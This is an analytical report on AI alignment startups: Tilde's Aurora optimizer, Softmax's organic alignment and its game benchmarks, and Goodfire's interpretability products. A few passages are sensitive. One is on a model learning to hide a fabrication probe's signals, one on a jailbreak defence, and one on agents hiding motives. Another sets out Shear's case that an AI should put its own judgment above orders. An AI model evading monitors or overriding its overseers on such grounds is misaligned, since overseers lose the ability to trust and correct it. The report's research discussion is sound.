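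In Tilde's own models, the neurons split into a group that received about equal shares and a group that received almost nothing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes Tilde's first account of the work in *Import AI 457*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, including its finding that more than a quarter of the neurons were effectively dead by step 500 and never recovered.

Dewulf and colleagues then looked for dead neurons in two open models that other companies had trained with Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if it would receive less than 1 per cent of an equal share of the update in both matrices and its typical activation was below 5 per cent of its layer's median. Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model from Essential AI, had about 5,630 dead neurons, mostly in its early layers. Almost all of them were dead on web text, code and maths, so they were not neurons that activate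 only for a particular subject. The other model, Laguna-XS.2, had 28.6 per cent dead neurons in its first layer.

These figures show that the fault exists outside Tilde's experiments, but they don't make it look disastrous. Rnj-1 has 524,288 MLP neurons, so only about 1 per cent of them were dead. Laguna's first layer is its only ordinary MLP. Its other layers use small experts whose matrices are wider than they are tall, and Muon treats the neurons in those matrices evenly. Many of the largest open models also consist mainly of small experts, so they probably have less to gain from a repair.

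### Repairing the update

An earlier optimizer, NorMuon, rescales the rows after Muon's step so that they have roughly equal lengths. Dewulf and colleagues object that this spoils the result of Muon's step. If every row of a tall matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns has length 1, the squared lengths add up to *m*, but they must add up to *n* if all the matrix's strengths equal 1. Their experiments suggest that calculating *UV*ᵀ more accurately improves training. A 340-million-parameter model trained with Muon's usual quick approximation had a loss of 2.607, and an almost exact calculation lowered this to 2.577.

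Aurora instead gives every row a squared length of *n*/*m*, which adds up to the right total. It makes all the rows equally long, evens out the strengths, and then repeats both steps, because each one slightly disturbs the other. It applies this only to the tall matrices and leaves Muon to handle the rest. In the three-neuron example, a simplified version of the procedure corrects most of the imbalance at once:

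| Update | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |
| One round | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Two rounds | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Three rounds | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Equal shares | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The real algorithm also damps each adjustment so that the alternating steps settle more reliably. Dewulf and colleagues prove that these steps converge if they start close enough to a suitable solution. On a gradient from a training run, three rounds came very close to meeting both conditions. They also wrote a more exact solver whose updates followed the gradient more closely, but it is far too slow for training large models.

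### How much Aurora helps

The largest test used models with 1.1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. U-NorMuon, Tilde's intermediate design, rescales the rows of tall matrices only once, after Muon's step.

| Optimizer | MMLU | Average of the seven other tests | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 29.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |
| NorMuon | 30.1 | 58.7 | 55.1 |
| U-NorMuon | 29.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
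| Aurora | 38.8 | 59.8 | 57.2 |

Aurora has the best average, but nearly all of its advantage over Muon comes from MMLU, one of the eight tests. Tilde argues, in a passage Clark quotes, that MLP layers do most of a model's memorising, so repairing them should help most on a test of knowledge. But U-NorMuon also eliminated the dead neurons, and it scored slightly below Muon on MMLU. Either Aurora's more exact update matters a great deal for MMLU, or something else raised its score.

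Perhaps only the Aurora model had learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. The other three scored barely above the 25 per cent that guessing gives on MMLU. A small model's score can rise quickly once it learns to match an answer to its letter, even if it has gained little knowledge. Several more training runs with different random starting points would help to settle this.

The evidence for a modest general improvement is better. At 340 million parameters, Aurora raised the average score from 45.6 to 46.4, and U-NorMuon lowered the loss from 2.591 to 2.561. Aurora's advantage in loss also grew as Tilde widened the MLP layers. The diagnosis predicts this, because wider layers have taller matrices. Clark reports that Alexander Doria of the AI company Pleias found Aurora better than Muon and the older optimizer AdamW on a 600-million-parameter model.

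Tilde also entered Aurora in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. Aurora alone needed 25 fewer steps than NorMuon, a reduction of less than 1 per cent. Combined with other methods, it reached the target in 3,175 steps, a record at the time.

The extra calculations slowed training of the 1.1-billion-parameter model on a single chip by 24 per cent with two rounds and 37 per cent with three. With eight chips, the software could do most of this work while the chips were exchanging data, and the slowdown fell to between 1 and 2 per cent. A developer training a large model would use many chips, so the slowdown should be small, but a 1 per cent reduction in training steps would barely offset it. The case for switching depends on the larger gains holding up in much bigger models, which Tilde has not tested.

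### A change of product, not of purpose

Tilde appears to have planned from early on to use interpretability to build better models. Its job advertisement, *ML Researcher*, says that understanding models could bring "paradigm shifts in throughput, performance, and safety", and lists designing new architectures among the duties. The company's description on Built In also promises AI that is as safe and "performant" as possible. Pai and Ben Keigwin worked on both Sieve and Aurora and carried the idea from one to the other.

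Tilde's product and likely buyer changed. Sieve was for companies that use a language model and want it to behave differently, while Aurora and MoMoE are for companies that train language models. In another advertisement, *ML Researcher (Internship and Full-time)*, Tilde Research lists "pretraining science" alongside interpretability and asks for expertise in fields such as optimizers. A recruitment directory, Fast AI Jobs' *Tilde jobs, careers, and hiring context*, calls Tilde an AI infrastructure company and doesn't mention interpretability. That probably makes the change look more complete than it is, since Aurora started from a study of individual neurons. But the study examined whether the neurons were learning, which can be determined without an SAE, rather than what they represented.

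### Is better training safety work?

Tilde argues that this work is safety research because the same understanding makes models both more capable and more reliable. A developer who can see why a neuron stops learning is closer to engineering a model than one who tries things until the loss falls. This ability might later help developers notice that training is giving a model a bad goal and correct it before training ends. A company whose training methods are popular could also spread safety techniques to developers who would never buy a separate alignment product.

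The objection is that Aurora improves capabilities now, while its benefits for safety are hypothetical. Dewulf and colleagues measured loss, benchmark scores and training speed, none of which shows whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. A more efficient optimizer helps careful and careless developers equally, and could bring dangerous systems closer before anyone knows how to control them. On this evidence, Aurora is capability research that uses some interpretability methods. Its effect on the pace of AI is probably small, for the same reason that its commercial value is uncertain.

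Other people might soon have found similar improvements anyway. Clark describes an experiment in which the company Prime Intellect set AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic to work on the same training contest. The agents made about 10,000 runs and beat the human baseline. They were good at combining and tuning known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas, so a diagnosis like Tilde's still had value. But those agents used models from spring 2026, and newer ones are considerably stronger.

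Interpretability can also be used in training to address safety more directly. Two of Goodfire's founders explained the company's approach, which it calls "intentional design", in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Don't Fight Backprop*. In one experiment, a probe detected signs that a model was making things up, and training rewarded the model for avoiding those signs. The model could learn to hide the signs while continuing to make things up, which would leave developers with a less honest model and a probe that no longer worked. According to Web Directions' summary of the interview, *Don’t Fight Backprop*, Goodfire reduced the fabrications and avoided this problem by keeping the probe fixed during training.

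That experiment has a plausible safety benefit and a risk of its own, while Aurora has little of either. The summary also says that Goodfire publishes its research selectively. Tilde released the code for Sieve, MoMoE and Aurora, so outsiders can check its results, but Tilde can't stop anyone from using the code.

### Customers and staff

Tilde released Aurora openly, which also makes it as hard to charge for as Aligned AI's free prompt screen. Tilde could still earn money by designing architectures or training models for clients, or by keeping its next method private. The papers and job advertisements contain no mention of a paying customer or of revenue. Benchify was a partner in a case study, not the user of a finished product.

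Tilde has remained small. Fast AI Jobs lists at most ten employees, and five people wrote the Aurora paper. With $8 million in reported seed funding, a team of that size can afford experiments on models with a billion parameters, but not a convincing test on models as large as the ones its potential customers train.

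## Research first and a product later: Softmax

Aligned AI, Guide Labs and Tilde Research each built something another company could use, such as an algorithm, a model or a faster training method. Softmax started with the scientific question of how separate individuals come to act as one group. Its founders think the answer would show how to make AI systems that want to cooperate with people. They put off deciding what to sell until they knew more.

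### Cells, ants and teams

Softmax calls its theory organic alignment. Softmax's *Align to flourish* describes individuals who depend on one another and take on a shared goal, the healthy development of their group. Muscle cells and liver cells do different work, but both help keep the same body alive. Ants in a colony and people in a good team also divide the work. Nobody has to direct the whole group, because each member finds a role by responding to the others.

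The company contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, its term for making a model follow rules or obey a person. An obedient model can only do as well as its orders allow, and the more capable it becomes, the more often its judgment will be better than that of whoever wrote its rules. Control therefore works less well as systems become more capable, which is when people need it most.

In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, a Complex Systems podcast interview recorded in July 2025, Shear also argued that an AI that does whatever its user wants will help a terrorist make sarin. If it follows a company's or a government's rules instead, he said, whoever writes the rules gains enormous power over everyone else. Shear would prefer an AI like a good soldier, who obeys orders because he cares about his country and would put the country first if the two conflicted.

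Chatbots already refuse to help with nerve gas after ordinary training, so that example doesn't require a new kind of AI. It is harder to answer Shear's point that no fixed set of rules can keep up with the changing needs of a family or a country. He compares alignment to family life, where people stay close only by continually renewing the relationship.

Softmax's comparison with nature is weakest when applied to people and AI systems, the case that matters most to the company. The cells in a body carry almost the same genes and can usually pass them on only through that body, so evolution has favoured cells that cooperate. Worker ants are close relatives, and most never breed. People and AI systems have no such shared interest. Human teams are a better comparison, since their members can be strangers. But teammates cooperate partly because they are roughly equal in strength and can sue,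 fire or avoid one another. People might have little such power over an AI much more capable than they are.

### Being able to align and actually doing it

According to TBPN Digest, Shear divides alignment into two questions: whether a system has the capacity to align with others, and whether it does so. Almost every child is born with the capacity, but not every child grows up to use it. Shear expects the first to be an engineering problem and the second to be more like parenting.

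In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, he explained the capacity in more detail. An instruction is only a description of a goal, so an AI has to work out which goal the speaker meant, weigh it against its other goals, and choose actions that achieve it. A robot told to clean a room that puts the baby in the bin has failed at the first step. People are good at this step because they have theory of mind, the ability to model what someone else knows and wants.

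Theory of mind does not make anyone kind, since a confidence trickster also needs plenty of it. An AI that was able to align but didn't could be more dangerous than one that was bad at it. Shear thinks the difference is care, which he describes as how much weight a mind gives to what happens to someone. He guesses that care comes from reward, so that an agent comes to care about whatever accompanied survival or a high score during its training.

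If he is right, Softmax faces the problem Aligned AI faced in CoinRun. An agent that earned points by helping its teammates might have learned to care about them, or it might have learned to help whoever raises its score. Both goals produce the same behaviour in training. Shear hopes that AIs with a good understanding of themselves and each other will recognise people as similar beings and care about them too. He did not cite an experiment in which this happened.

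### Is a capable AI a tool or a being?

Séb Krier, who leads AGI policy work at Google DeepMind, debated Shear in a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025). Krier agreed that nobody can settle human values once and then fix them in a machine. He compared the task to liberal democracy, which lets people with different values argue and live together. But he thought even a superhuman AI could remain a tool that extends what people can do, and he pointed out that a model that says it is hungry does not need food.

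Shear asked what observation would change Krier's mind, and Krier said he would have to think about it. Shear's test was to interact with an AI for a long time. If it kept acting like a person and he came to care about it, he would conclude it was one, unless somebody showed him he had been tricked. Krier called this circular, since Shear would be using his own feelings to decide whether the AI deserved them.

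Shear also proposed a test that doesn't depend on his feelings. He would look for states the system keeps returning to, then for models of those states, and then for models of the models. He thinks pleasure and pain need a second level and that something like a person would have about six. He is sure current language models don't have all six. Krier replied that mistakes in either direction do harm, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to treat a machine as a being.

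Softmax can do useful research without settling whether a machine can have feelings, because a machine without them could still be a good or a bad teammate. The question matters more for what the company could sell. Shear says that a being people steer, but that cannot steer them back, is a slave. If Softmax built an AI that he considered a person, by his own reasoning it could not sell copies to customers who wanted an obedient worker. His nearest idea for a product avoids the problem. It is a digital guard dog that watches a computer for scams and cares about its owner as a dog would.

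### Cancer and other failures

Patrick McKenzie, who hosts Complex Systems, objected that cells sometimes become cancerous and multiply for themselves instead of serving the body. Shear replied that most cells never do this, and that cells exposed to something likely to make them cancerous often kill themselves first. Immune systems and police forces deal with the exceptions, but he thinks most of the order in a body or a society comes from members who care about the whole. He expects some AIs to turn bad and other AIs to stop them.

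That works well enough in human society, where one criminal can usually do only limited harm. But Shear imagines as many as billions of AIs. If there were a billion and one in a million went bad, there would be 1,000 bad AIs, each of which might be able to do far more damage than a person.

By Shear's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that really cared about people would be safe, but thinks Softmax has no chance of building one. Shear admits that Yudkowsky could be right. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that a superhuman tool under human control would end in disaster, even if the control worked, he adds, because no user is wise enough to direct that much power. So if organic alignment fails, the only safe alternative Shear offers is to stop building such systems, which he considers unrealistic.

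### Learning together in MettaGrid

Softmax studies these questions with small agents in a simulated world. *Align to flourish* compares the founders' aim with structural engineering, where people can put up impressive buildings by intuition but need theory and calculation for a skyscraper. The company therefore wants a mathematical theory of how groups align, and simple games to test it in.

Part of the theory is about how to tell when individuals have become a group. Shear told McKenzie that Softmax had sponsored work on "causal emergence", which measures how much each level of organisation helps to predict behaviour. For example, an employee's habits and her company's deadlines both help to predict what she does on a given day. If she also changes what the company does, she is to that extent part of a larger whole. The calculation was still too slow for large systems.

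The games run in a grid world called MettaGrid. *MettaGrid Environment*, published by Metta-AI from Softmax's code account, describes agents that manage their energy, harvest resources, fight and share. They are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes them more likely to repeat actions that brought a reward. Several agents learn at once, so each has to cope with others whose behaviour keeps changing.

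Bloomin, in *Metta Learning*, proposed making such agents cooperate through reward sharing. The idea comes from kin selection, the theory that animals help relatives because relatives carry many of the same genes. In a simple version, an agent receives its own reward plus a fraction *r* of another agent's. Helping is then worthwhile when:

*r* × benefit to the other agent > cost to the helper

Suppose an agent can give up 2 units of energy so that another agent gains 5. If *r* is 0, it loses 2 by helping. If *r* is 0.5, it receives 2.5 back and comes out 0.5 ahead, so it learns to share. Researchers can vary *r* from pair to pair to create a world of close allies, distant relations and rivals. Bloomin hoped that living in this world would make agents more cooperative and more generally intelligent.

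But the researchers choose *r*, and outside the simulation nobody can set it for an AI and a stranger it meets. Agents trained this way might cooperate only as far as they had learned to expect a share of their partner's reward. To show that they had learned to cooperate more broadly, Softmax would have to test them with partners whose rewards they did not share.

### Why the agents should not settle

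Most machine learning aims for convergence, when a model has found a good solution and stops changing much. Shear wants his agents to stay, in his words, "converging but not converged". If they settle too early, they learn a particular task rather than how to get along with others.

The difference shows when two agents have to pass each other in a corridor. If both learn to always step left, they never collide and have nothing more to learn. But if one of them then meets a stranger who always steps right, the two collide every time. An agent that had trained with many kinds of partner might watch what the other does and adjust.

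Continued learning has its own dangers, which Shear explained to McKenzie by comparing a learning system to a balloon with struts inside. If too much new information comes in too fast, the balloon bursts, as in catastrophic forgetting, when a network loses what it had learned. If all the material goes into one kind of strut, the balloon becomes rigid, as in mode collapse, when a model makes the same prediction whatever happens. Developers avoid both by making models very large and freezing them after training, but Softmax can't freeze its agents without giving up the adaptation it wants.

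Shear concedes that no system can learn forever. He expects AIs to age, pass on a compact version of what they have learned, and be replaced. AIs that keep learning would be awkward to sell. A customer can test a frozen model before buying it and know it will behave the same way next month, but a learning model could pass the test and then change. Each customer's copy would also learn different things, so the seller would have to check each one separately.

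### A match of Cogs vs Clips

Softmax turned MettaGrid into a public test with the Alignment League Benchmark. In its first game, Cogs vs Clips, a team of agents called Cogs runs a colony on an asteroid and defends it against a swarm of machines called Clips. Under the original rules, described in Softmax's *the alignment league benchmark*, the Cogs produced and protected objects called hearts. They could communicate only by moving and by displaying symbols such as a heart or a pair of circling arrows. The symbols had no fixed meaning, so teammates had to work out what they meant. Teammates shared one score.

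Softmax's *CoGames*, the guide to the game's software, describes a later version built around territory. The Cogs and the Clips compete for points on the map called junctions, and each Cog can see only part of the map. Cogs collect equipment that gives them one of four roles:

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Miner | Gathers resources and deposits them at junctions the team controls |
| Aligner | Captures neutral junctions, at a cost of one heart and one unit of influence each |
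| Scrambler | Disrupts enemy junctions, at a cost of one heart each |
| Scout | Has its own abilities, which the guide does not explain |

A match might begin with two Cogs mining while a third becomes an aligner and takes the nearest neutral junction. The Clips expand too, and soon hold a junction the team wants. A scrambler has to disrupt that junction before an aligner can capture it, so the team uses two hearts and one unit of influence. The same two hearts could have started the capture of two neutral junctions. The team has to divide its roles, because it runs out of hearts and influence if everyone becomes an aligner and loses the map to the Clips if everyone mines.

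The agents receive a reward at every time-step in proportion to the territory they hold, so early captures are worth more. In a match of 1,000 steps, the default length for a practice game, a junction captured at step 100 and held to the end earns reward for 900 steps, while one captured at step 600 earns it for only 400. Two aligners that set off for the same junction waste time, and each has to guess the other's plan to avoid this.

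### What the benchmark counts as success

Softmax wanted to score how good a teammate an agent is. It put agents from different developers into random teams and compared the results using Value Over Replacement Policy (VORP), where a policy is the program that chooses an agent's actions.

VORP = average team score with the new policy − average team score with only the pool's other policies

If teams drawn from the existing pool average 100 points, and teams that include a newcomer average 112, the newcomer's VORP is 12. A negative VORP means teams do worse with the newcomer. New policies started in a qualifying pool, and those that scored above a threshold moved up to a competition pool.

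Random teams are a good feature because a policy can't do well just by having a routine that works only with copies of itself. But the measure needs a lot of matches. If team scores had a standard deviation of 20 points and each average came from 100 matches, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a VORP of 3 could easily be luck.

VORP's larger problem is that it measures teamwork and ordinary skill together. A miner that finds the shortest path to every deposit will raise its team's score even if it ignores everyone else. Researchers could separate the two by also testing each policy in a team of its own copies. A policy that scored 120 with copies and 80 with strangers would be skilled but rigid, while one that scored 105 and 100 would be better at adapting.

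All the Cogs on a team also have the same goal, because the designers gave them a joint score. The game tests whether agents can coordinate on a goal someone else chose, which is closer to Shear's first question than to his second. Softmax acknowledged that the goals were fixed, and planned to add games in which agents had to develop shared goals and eventually shared values. It also planned to bring in human players.

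### Do the lessons carry over to language models?

Krier liked the idea of learning values from the bottom up but was unsure what it would look like in today's AI systems. Shear answered with a comparison to language models, which developers train on every kind of text before fine-tuning them to write a good email. Softmax would train agents on every kind of social situation, including teams that form, split up and change their rules, then fine-tune them for a particular job. He called the result a "surrogate model for cooperation".

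The comparison leaves out one reason language models work so well, which is that they train on text and tasks such as writing emails also use text. MettaGrid's agents are small, and Shear said they were not based on language models. They see a grid and choose moves on it, so a network trained there could not follow a written request or join a meeting. Knowledge of how to train agents could still carry over. If a certain mixture of partners stopped small agents from becoming rigid, a developer could try the same mixture on language models.

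*Align to flourish* describes a longer route. Small groups of aligned agents would act together as larger agents, which would learn to align with each other, and the cycle would repeat until the agents could align with people. Each stage depends on the lessons of the previous one continuing to hold. Softmax has published little to show that the first stage works. *Writing*, the company's list of its essays, includes mission statements, philosophical pieces and an October 2026 survey of alignment research, but no report of a training experiment. The guides to the benchmark explain how to look up the leaderboard but give no scores.

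The evidence that AI models work together poorly is stronger than the evidence that Softmax can fix this. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent given the same total work. Shear has noticed a similar problem in group conversations, where language models join in or stay quiet at the wrong times. He blames training that consists mostly of coding, maths and conversations with one person. But models have improved a great deal since *CooperBench* appeared in January, and they may learn teamwork from ordinary training before Softmax has anything better to offer.

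### The red and blue buttons

In April 2026 a Softmax researcher wrote directly about language models in *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026). The paper discussed a poll that had spread on Twitter, which imagined everyone in the world pressing one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everybody lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live.

Agarwal compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and related models that reasoned for longer or shorter times. Models that answered quickly often chose blue, while those that reasoned at length or had trained heavily on formal problems more often chose red. The latter tended to argue that red is safe whatever other people do.

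He suspects that training on maths and code teaches models to find the best individual answer while treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed. But he gives no counts, and he warns that small changes in wording can change a model's answer. Red is not clearly the selfish choice either, because nobody dies if everyone presses it. For these reasons, the comparison does not measure how cooperative the models are.

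The argument for red is also less complete than it looks. Take a group of 101 people, and consider one voter's choice once the other 100 have voted:

| Others who pressed blue | The voter presses red | The voter presses blue |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | The others who pressed blue die | They die, and so does the voter |
| Exactly 50 | 50 people die | Nobody dies |
| 51 or more | Nobody dies | Nobody dies |

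Red is never worse for the voter's own survival. For someone who values every life equally, the better button depends on how the others are likely to vote. If every number of blue votes from 0 to 100 is equally likely, a voter who presses blue has a 1 in 101 chance of saving 50 people and a 50 in 101 chance of dying without saving anyone. The expected gain and loss are both about half a life, so the buttons tie, although Agarwal says in a footnote that red still comes out ahead under most assumptions about how others will vote. Such a voter does better by pressing blue if they expect a close result and red if they expect a large red majority.

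This supports Agarwal's main point that the hard part is knowing what kind of population one belongs to. The most people die when blue narrowly loses. If the poll were repeated, people could learn from earlier results and vote with the majority. He therefore proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", in which models would train among other agents in situations where reputation, bargaining and broken trust had real consequences. He had not yet trained a model this way. He admits that such training could go wrong, since competing agents may get better at hiding their motives.

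### From a benchmark to game leagues

Softmax launched in March 2025 with ten people, as a research laboratory that also hoped to make money. It still had no business model that June, but Shear thought it might sell its infrastructure if the infrastructure proved valuable. The company had to build it anyway, because existing software was not designed for large numbers of agents that learn continuously from one another.

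The benchmark did not last long in its original form. In *cogames* (2026), a notice from 30 May, Softmax told users that it had retired CoGames and replaced it with a system called Coworld. It did not transfer the Cogs vs Clips set-ups, because they depended on infrastructure that no longer existed. Outside researchers would have to rebuild much of the test to repeat an old result.

A Coworld is a packaged game, with the rules for connecting players to it and the records of each match. Softmax's *Platform overview* explains how to enter a league. Entrants choose a game, build a program to play it, upload it and request test matches on Softmax's servers. They use the results to improve the program before submitting it. A coding agent can do much of this work. Softmax invites people to compare Claude with Codex, adjust an agent's memory and prompts, or train a model of their own. It also hosts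 new games for free.

Softmax's *Build and evaluate agents in Coworlds* presents the games as a way to study how agents cooperate, specialise and form groups. Some of the games fit that description well. A November 2026 release of *Coworld* supports league matches in which people and agents play together, as Softmax had promised for the benchmark. Working with coding agents also brings the research closer to the AI systems that people use.

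In MettaGrid, agents adapted to each other through rewards, but much of the learning in the leagues now happens between matches, when a person and a coding agent can read the replay and rewrite the player. Their aim is to climb the rankings, and each game has its own scoring rules, so a high rank need not mean that a player makes its team better. Softmax gives Crewrift as an example of a social-deduction game, in which some players hide their roles from the others. Winning such a game can take skill at deception as well as at understanding people. Softmax also describes a league for Sokoban, a crate-pushing puzzle, that counts the levels a player solves. That count can show whether an agent plans well, but it provides little evidence about organic alignment.

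It is also unclear who would pay Softmax. Its website menu links to documentation, terms and a privacy policy, but not to prices, and the company names no paying users. Developers can keep the evidence from their test matches private, which business customers would probably want. Softmax might eventually charge for this privacy, or sell its games to AI developers as training environments.

Softmax has come to describe itself less as a business. On its home page in autumn 2026, it called itself "an independent research lab" supported by a small group of individuals and organisations that share its goal. Softmax has taken venture funding, although this description would also fit a charity. Neither its home page nor its team page gives its legal form, so the new wording does not show that investors have given up their claim to a return.

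Shear told Krier that his main hope for Softmax was to get other people to work on the same question, and that if somebody else solved it first, his reaction would be "thank God". That is a good attitude for a researcher, but Softmax's investors would have less reason to be pleased.

By November 2026, Goldstein had moved to the board, leaving Shear and Bloomin in charge. Softmax's *Team* credits Goldstein with bringing the idea of organic alignment into the company's multi-agent research, but gives no date or reason for his move. The staff still included a researcher working on models that keep learning, and people who build the game engine and the tools for testing agents.

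## Selling alignment tools and services to other AI developers

Goodfire was founded in June 2024 and by that December was selling Ember, which let developers adjust the features inside two of Meta's open language models. Softmax, by contrast, put off choosing a product until it knew more. Synth Labs, Leap Labs and Conjecture started before Goodfire and also tried to sell to people who build or run AI models, but only Goodfire is known to have grown into a large company.

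Goodfire's founders had settled on a business early. *Goodfire* (Mehta, 2025), a profile for the venture firm Contrary, describes an essay that Eric Ho published in December 2023, before the company existed. Ho's argument was much like AE Studio's, but he also expected startups working on today's safety problems to be well placed to work on long-term ones.

### Finding and adjusting features through Ember

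To study a large model's internals, researchers have to run it on a lot of text and record its activations. Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of Ember's two models, represents each token at each layer as 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, recording one layer for a billion tokens would take about 16 terabytes of storage. Goodfire collected the activations, trained SAEs on them, and ran the models with the SAEs attached on its own servers, so a customer needed only an API key and a few lines of code.

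Goodfire's *Quickstart* guide takes customers through the process:

1. Find the features that matter for the task.
2. Raise or lower them to create a variant of the model.
3. Check which features are active in the customer's own data.
4. Save the variant and load it again later.

The first step, finding the right features, is the hardest because there are so many. Ember's customers could search by keyword or use Auto Steer, which took a short description of the desired behaviour and chose both the features and their strengths. They could also supply pairs of conversations, one good and one bad, and Ember would look for the features that separated them.

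In one of Goodfire's examples, the customer wants a chatbot that doesn't discuss celebrities' private lives. Ember found features for celebrities' names and relationships and set them to negative values. The model then described Brad Pitt as "a very interesting character" and left out his biography. Steering hides the facts without deleting them, because it changes the model's activations, not its weights. That is enough for a chatbot that people use through a website, but not for a model that others can download.

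Some uses only needed Ember to read the features. A program could switch to a longer set of instructions when the feature for coding requests became active, or stop the model mid-answer to look up a document. Goodfire also built a classifier for the mood of financial news from three features, including "gradual improvement" and "partial ownership stakes". It was right 75 per cent of the time. Goodfire suggested that such classifiers might be faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning a model, but it didn't report how accurate those alternatives were, so it is hard to say whether 75 per cent is good.

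The use of Ember closest to alignment was defending against jailbreaks. When a feature associated with jailbreaks became active, Ember turned up the model's refusal feature. This relied on activations the model already computed, whereas Aligned AI's screen has to query a second model several times per prompt. Goodfire said its defence had no effect on performance, speed or cost. However, it could only protect models that Goodfire hosted.

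### Why charging by the token was difficult

Ember cost $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and $1.90 for the larger one. According to Mehta, each organisation could process at most 50,000 tokens a minute and use Auto Steer at most 30 times a minute.

Checking a million customer-service conversations of 500 tokens each would cost a company $950 on the larger model, which is cheap. At 50,000 tokens a minute, it would take a week, which is fine for a research project but too slow for a busy service.

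The limit also restricted what Goodfire could earn. An organisation that used the larger model nonstop at full speed for a year would process about 26 billion tokens and pay about $50,000. Goodfire could have raised the limit for a big customer, but it would have needed more chips.

Ember's features were also specific to its two models. An SAE trained on Llama 3.3 70B doesn't work on a different model, so a customer who switched to a newer one would have to wait for Goodfire to collect activations and train new SAEs. The customers with the most to spend often had their own models, which would also have needed new SAEs.

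Goodfire deprecated the API and its demo in February 2026, so the hosted Ember service it launched in 2024 is no longer available. By April 2025, Goodfire was already describing Ember as a general platform for interpreting many kinds of model, with the Llama service as an early application. When it announced its Series B in February 2026, it called its platform a "model design environment" and did not mention Ember.

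### Working on a client's own model

Goodfire's best-known early project was with the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation. Arc had built Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. People can't judge whether a string of DNA letters makes sense by reading it, as they can with a language model's output, so there is more to gain from looking inside the model.

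Goodfire's researchers trained SAEs on activations from layer 26 of Evo 2 without using biological labels. Some features responded to the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps when it makes a protein, and introns, the parts it discards. Others responded to parts of protein structures or to DNA that viruses had left behind in bacteria.

The team then compared features with the known positions of such elements in real genomes, using the F1 score:

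F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fall on the right element, and recall is the share of those elements on which the feature activates. A feature that activated on 80 of 100 boundaries and in 20 other places would score 0.8 on precision, recall and F1. Mehta reports that most of the features scored highly.

This test shows that Evo 2 had learned biology that scientists already knew. A client would pay more for a new discovery, but there are no known answers to check one against. A feature that matches no known biology could be a discovery or a quirk of the model.

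Goodfire says it found a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, for detecting Alzheimer's disease while working on a model built by the company Prima Mente. The model had learned from epigenetic data, which record chemical marks that affect how genes behave. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a large model. For a diagnostics company, the finding may be worth more than any tool if the biomarkers also work in new groups of patients.

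Goodfire worked with the Mayo Clinic, using Evo 2 to produce predictions and possible explanations for 4.2 million genetic variants. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* notes that these are research outputs, not diagnoses. Anyone can use the outputs for free, so they don't bring in revenue directly, but they do advertise Goodfire's work to other medical organisations.

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, is a more ordinary customer and was among Ember's first partners. In October 2025, Goodfire described how Rakuten was using probes on SAE features in production to detect personal information in several languages. Companies usually have another language model check every message, which is expensive at Rakuten's scale. This is probably the best evidence that Goodfire's interpretability work has solved a routine business problem, because Rakuten continued past the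 first trial and put the result to use.

### A standard tool or researchers' time

In 2026 Goodfire introduced Silico, which began as an internal tool. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents it as a "model neuroscientist", an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's own model. For example, it can look for signs of undertraining or check whether a prediction depends on real biology or on an accident of the dataset. According to the research firm Verdantix, Silico runs on a researcher's Mac, and a version for businesses runs on the customer's own computers.

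The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an introduction to an interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam, gives a price of $1,000 a month for each user at a business. It also says that projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost seven figures. These prices allow a rough comparison with Ember:

| | Ember | Silico | Research project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.90 per million tokens (larger model) | $1,000 per user per month | $1 million or more for a large project |
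| Sales needed to earn $1 million in a year | 20 organisations, each at the limit all year | About 83 users | One client |
| Model studied | One of two Llama models | The customer's own | The client's own |
| Who does the work | The customer's developers | The customer's staff, with an AI agent | Goodfire's engineers |

Projects bring in money fastest, but they also take up the people who are hardest to hire. To take on ten times as many projects, Goodfire would need nearly ten times as many researchers. At the $300,000 a year assumed earlier for each of Guide Labs' staff, two researchers would cost $300,000 for six months and three would cost $900,000 for a year. A $1 million project would therefore be very profitable if it went quickly and barely profitable if the client's model turned out to be hard to understand, which nobody can know beforehand.

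Software is easier to sell repeatedly than services, because Goodfire doesn't need another researcher for each new Silico user. But the experiments that Silico's agent runs use computing power, and Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* allow extra charges when a customer exceeds its allotment.

One project can still make later projects cheaper. Goodfire used the same kind of SAE, BatchTopK, on Evo 2 and on an image generator, where it found 10,240 features that people could paint with on a grid. In February 2026 it described a system for collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model. No single client would want to pay for the whole system, but each new client with a very large model can benefit from it.

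The contract lets Goodfire keep much of what it learns. A client owns its model and data, and Goodfire may use them only to provide the service. But Goodfire owns the tools, methods and analyses it creates while working for the client, unless they agree otherwise. Goodfire also gets a permanent right to use records of how people work with Silico, including their prompts and the agent's experiments, to improve and train the platform, as long as it doesn't identify the client or reveal confidential information.

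A company might get from projects to a product this way. Its researchers learn which experiments are useful on many different models, and the agent then learns to run them. This could also help alignment, since a method developed for a drug company's model could later help someone monitor a chatbot. But a client may be reluctant to pay seven figures for work that improves a tool its competitors can rent for $1,000 a month.

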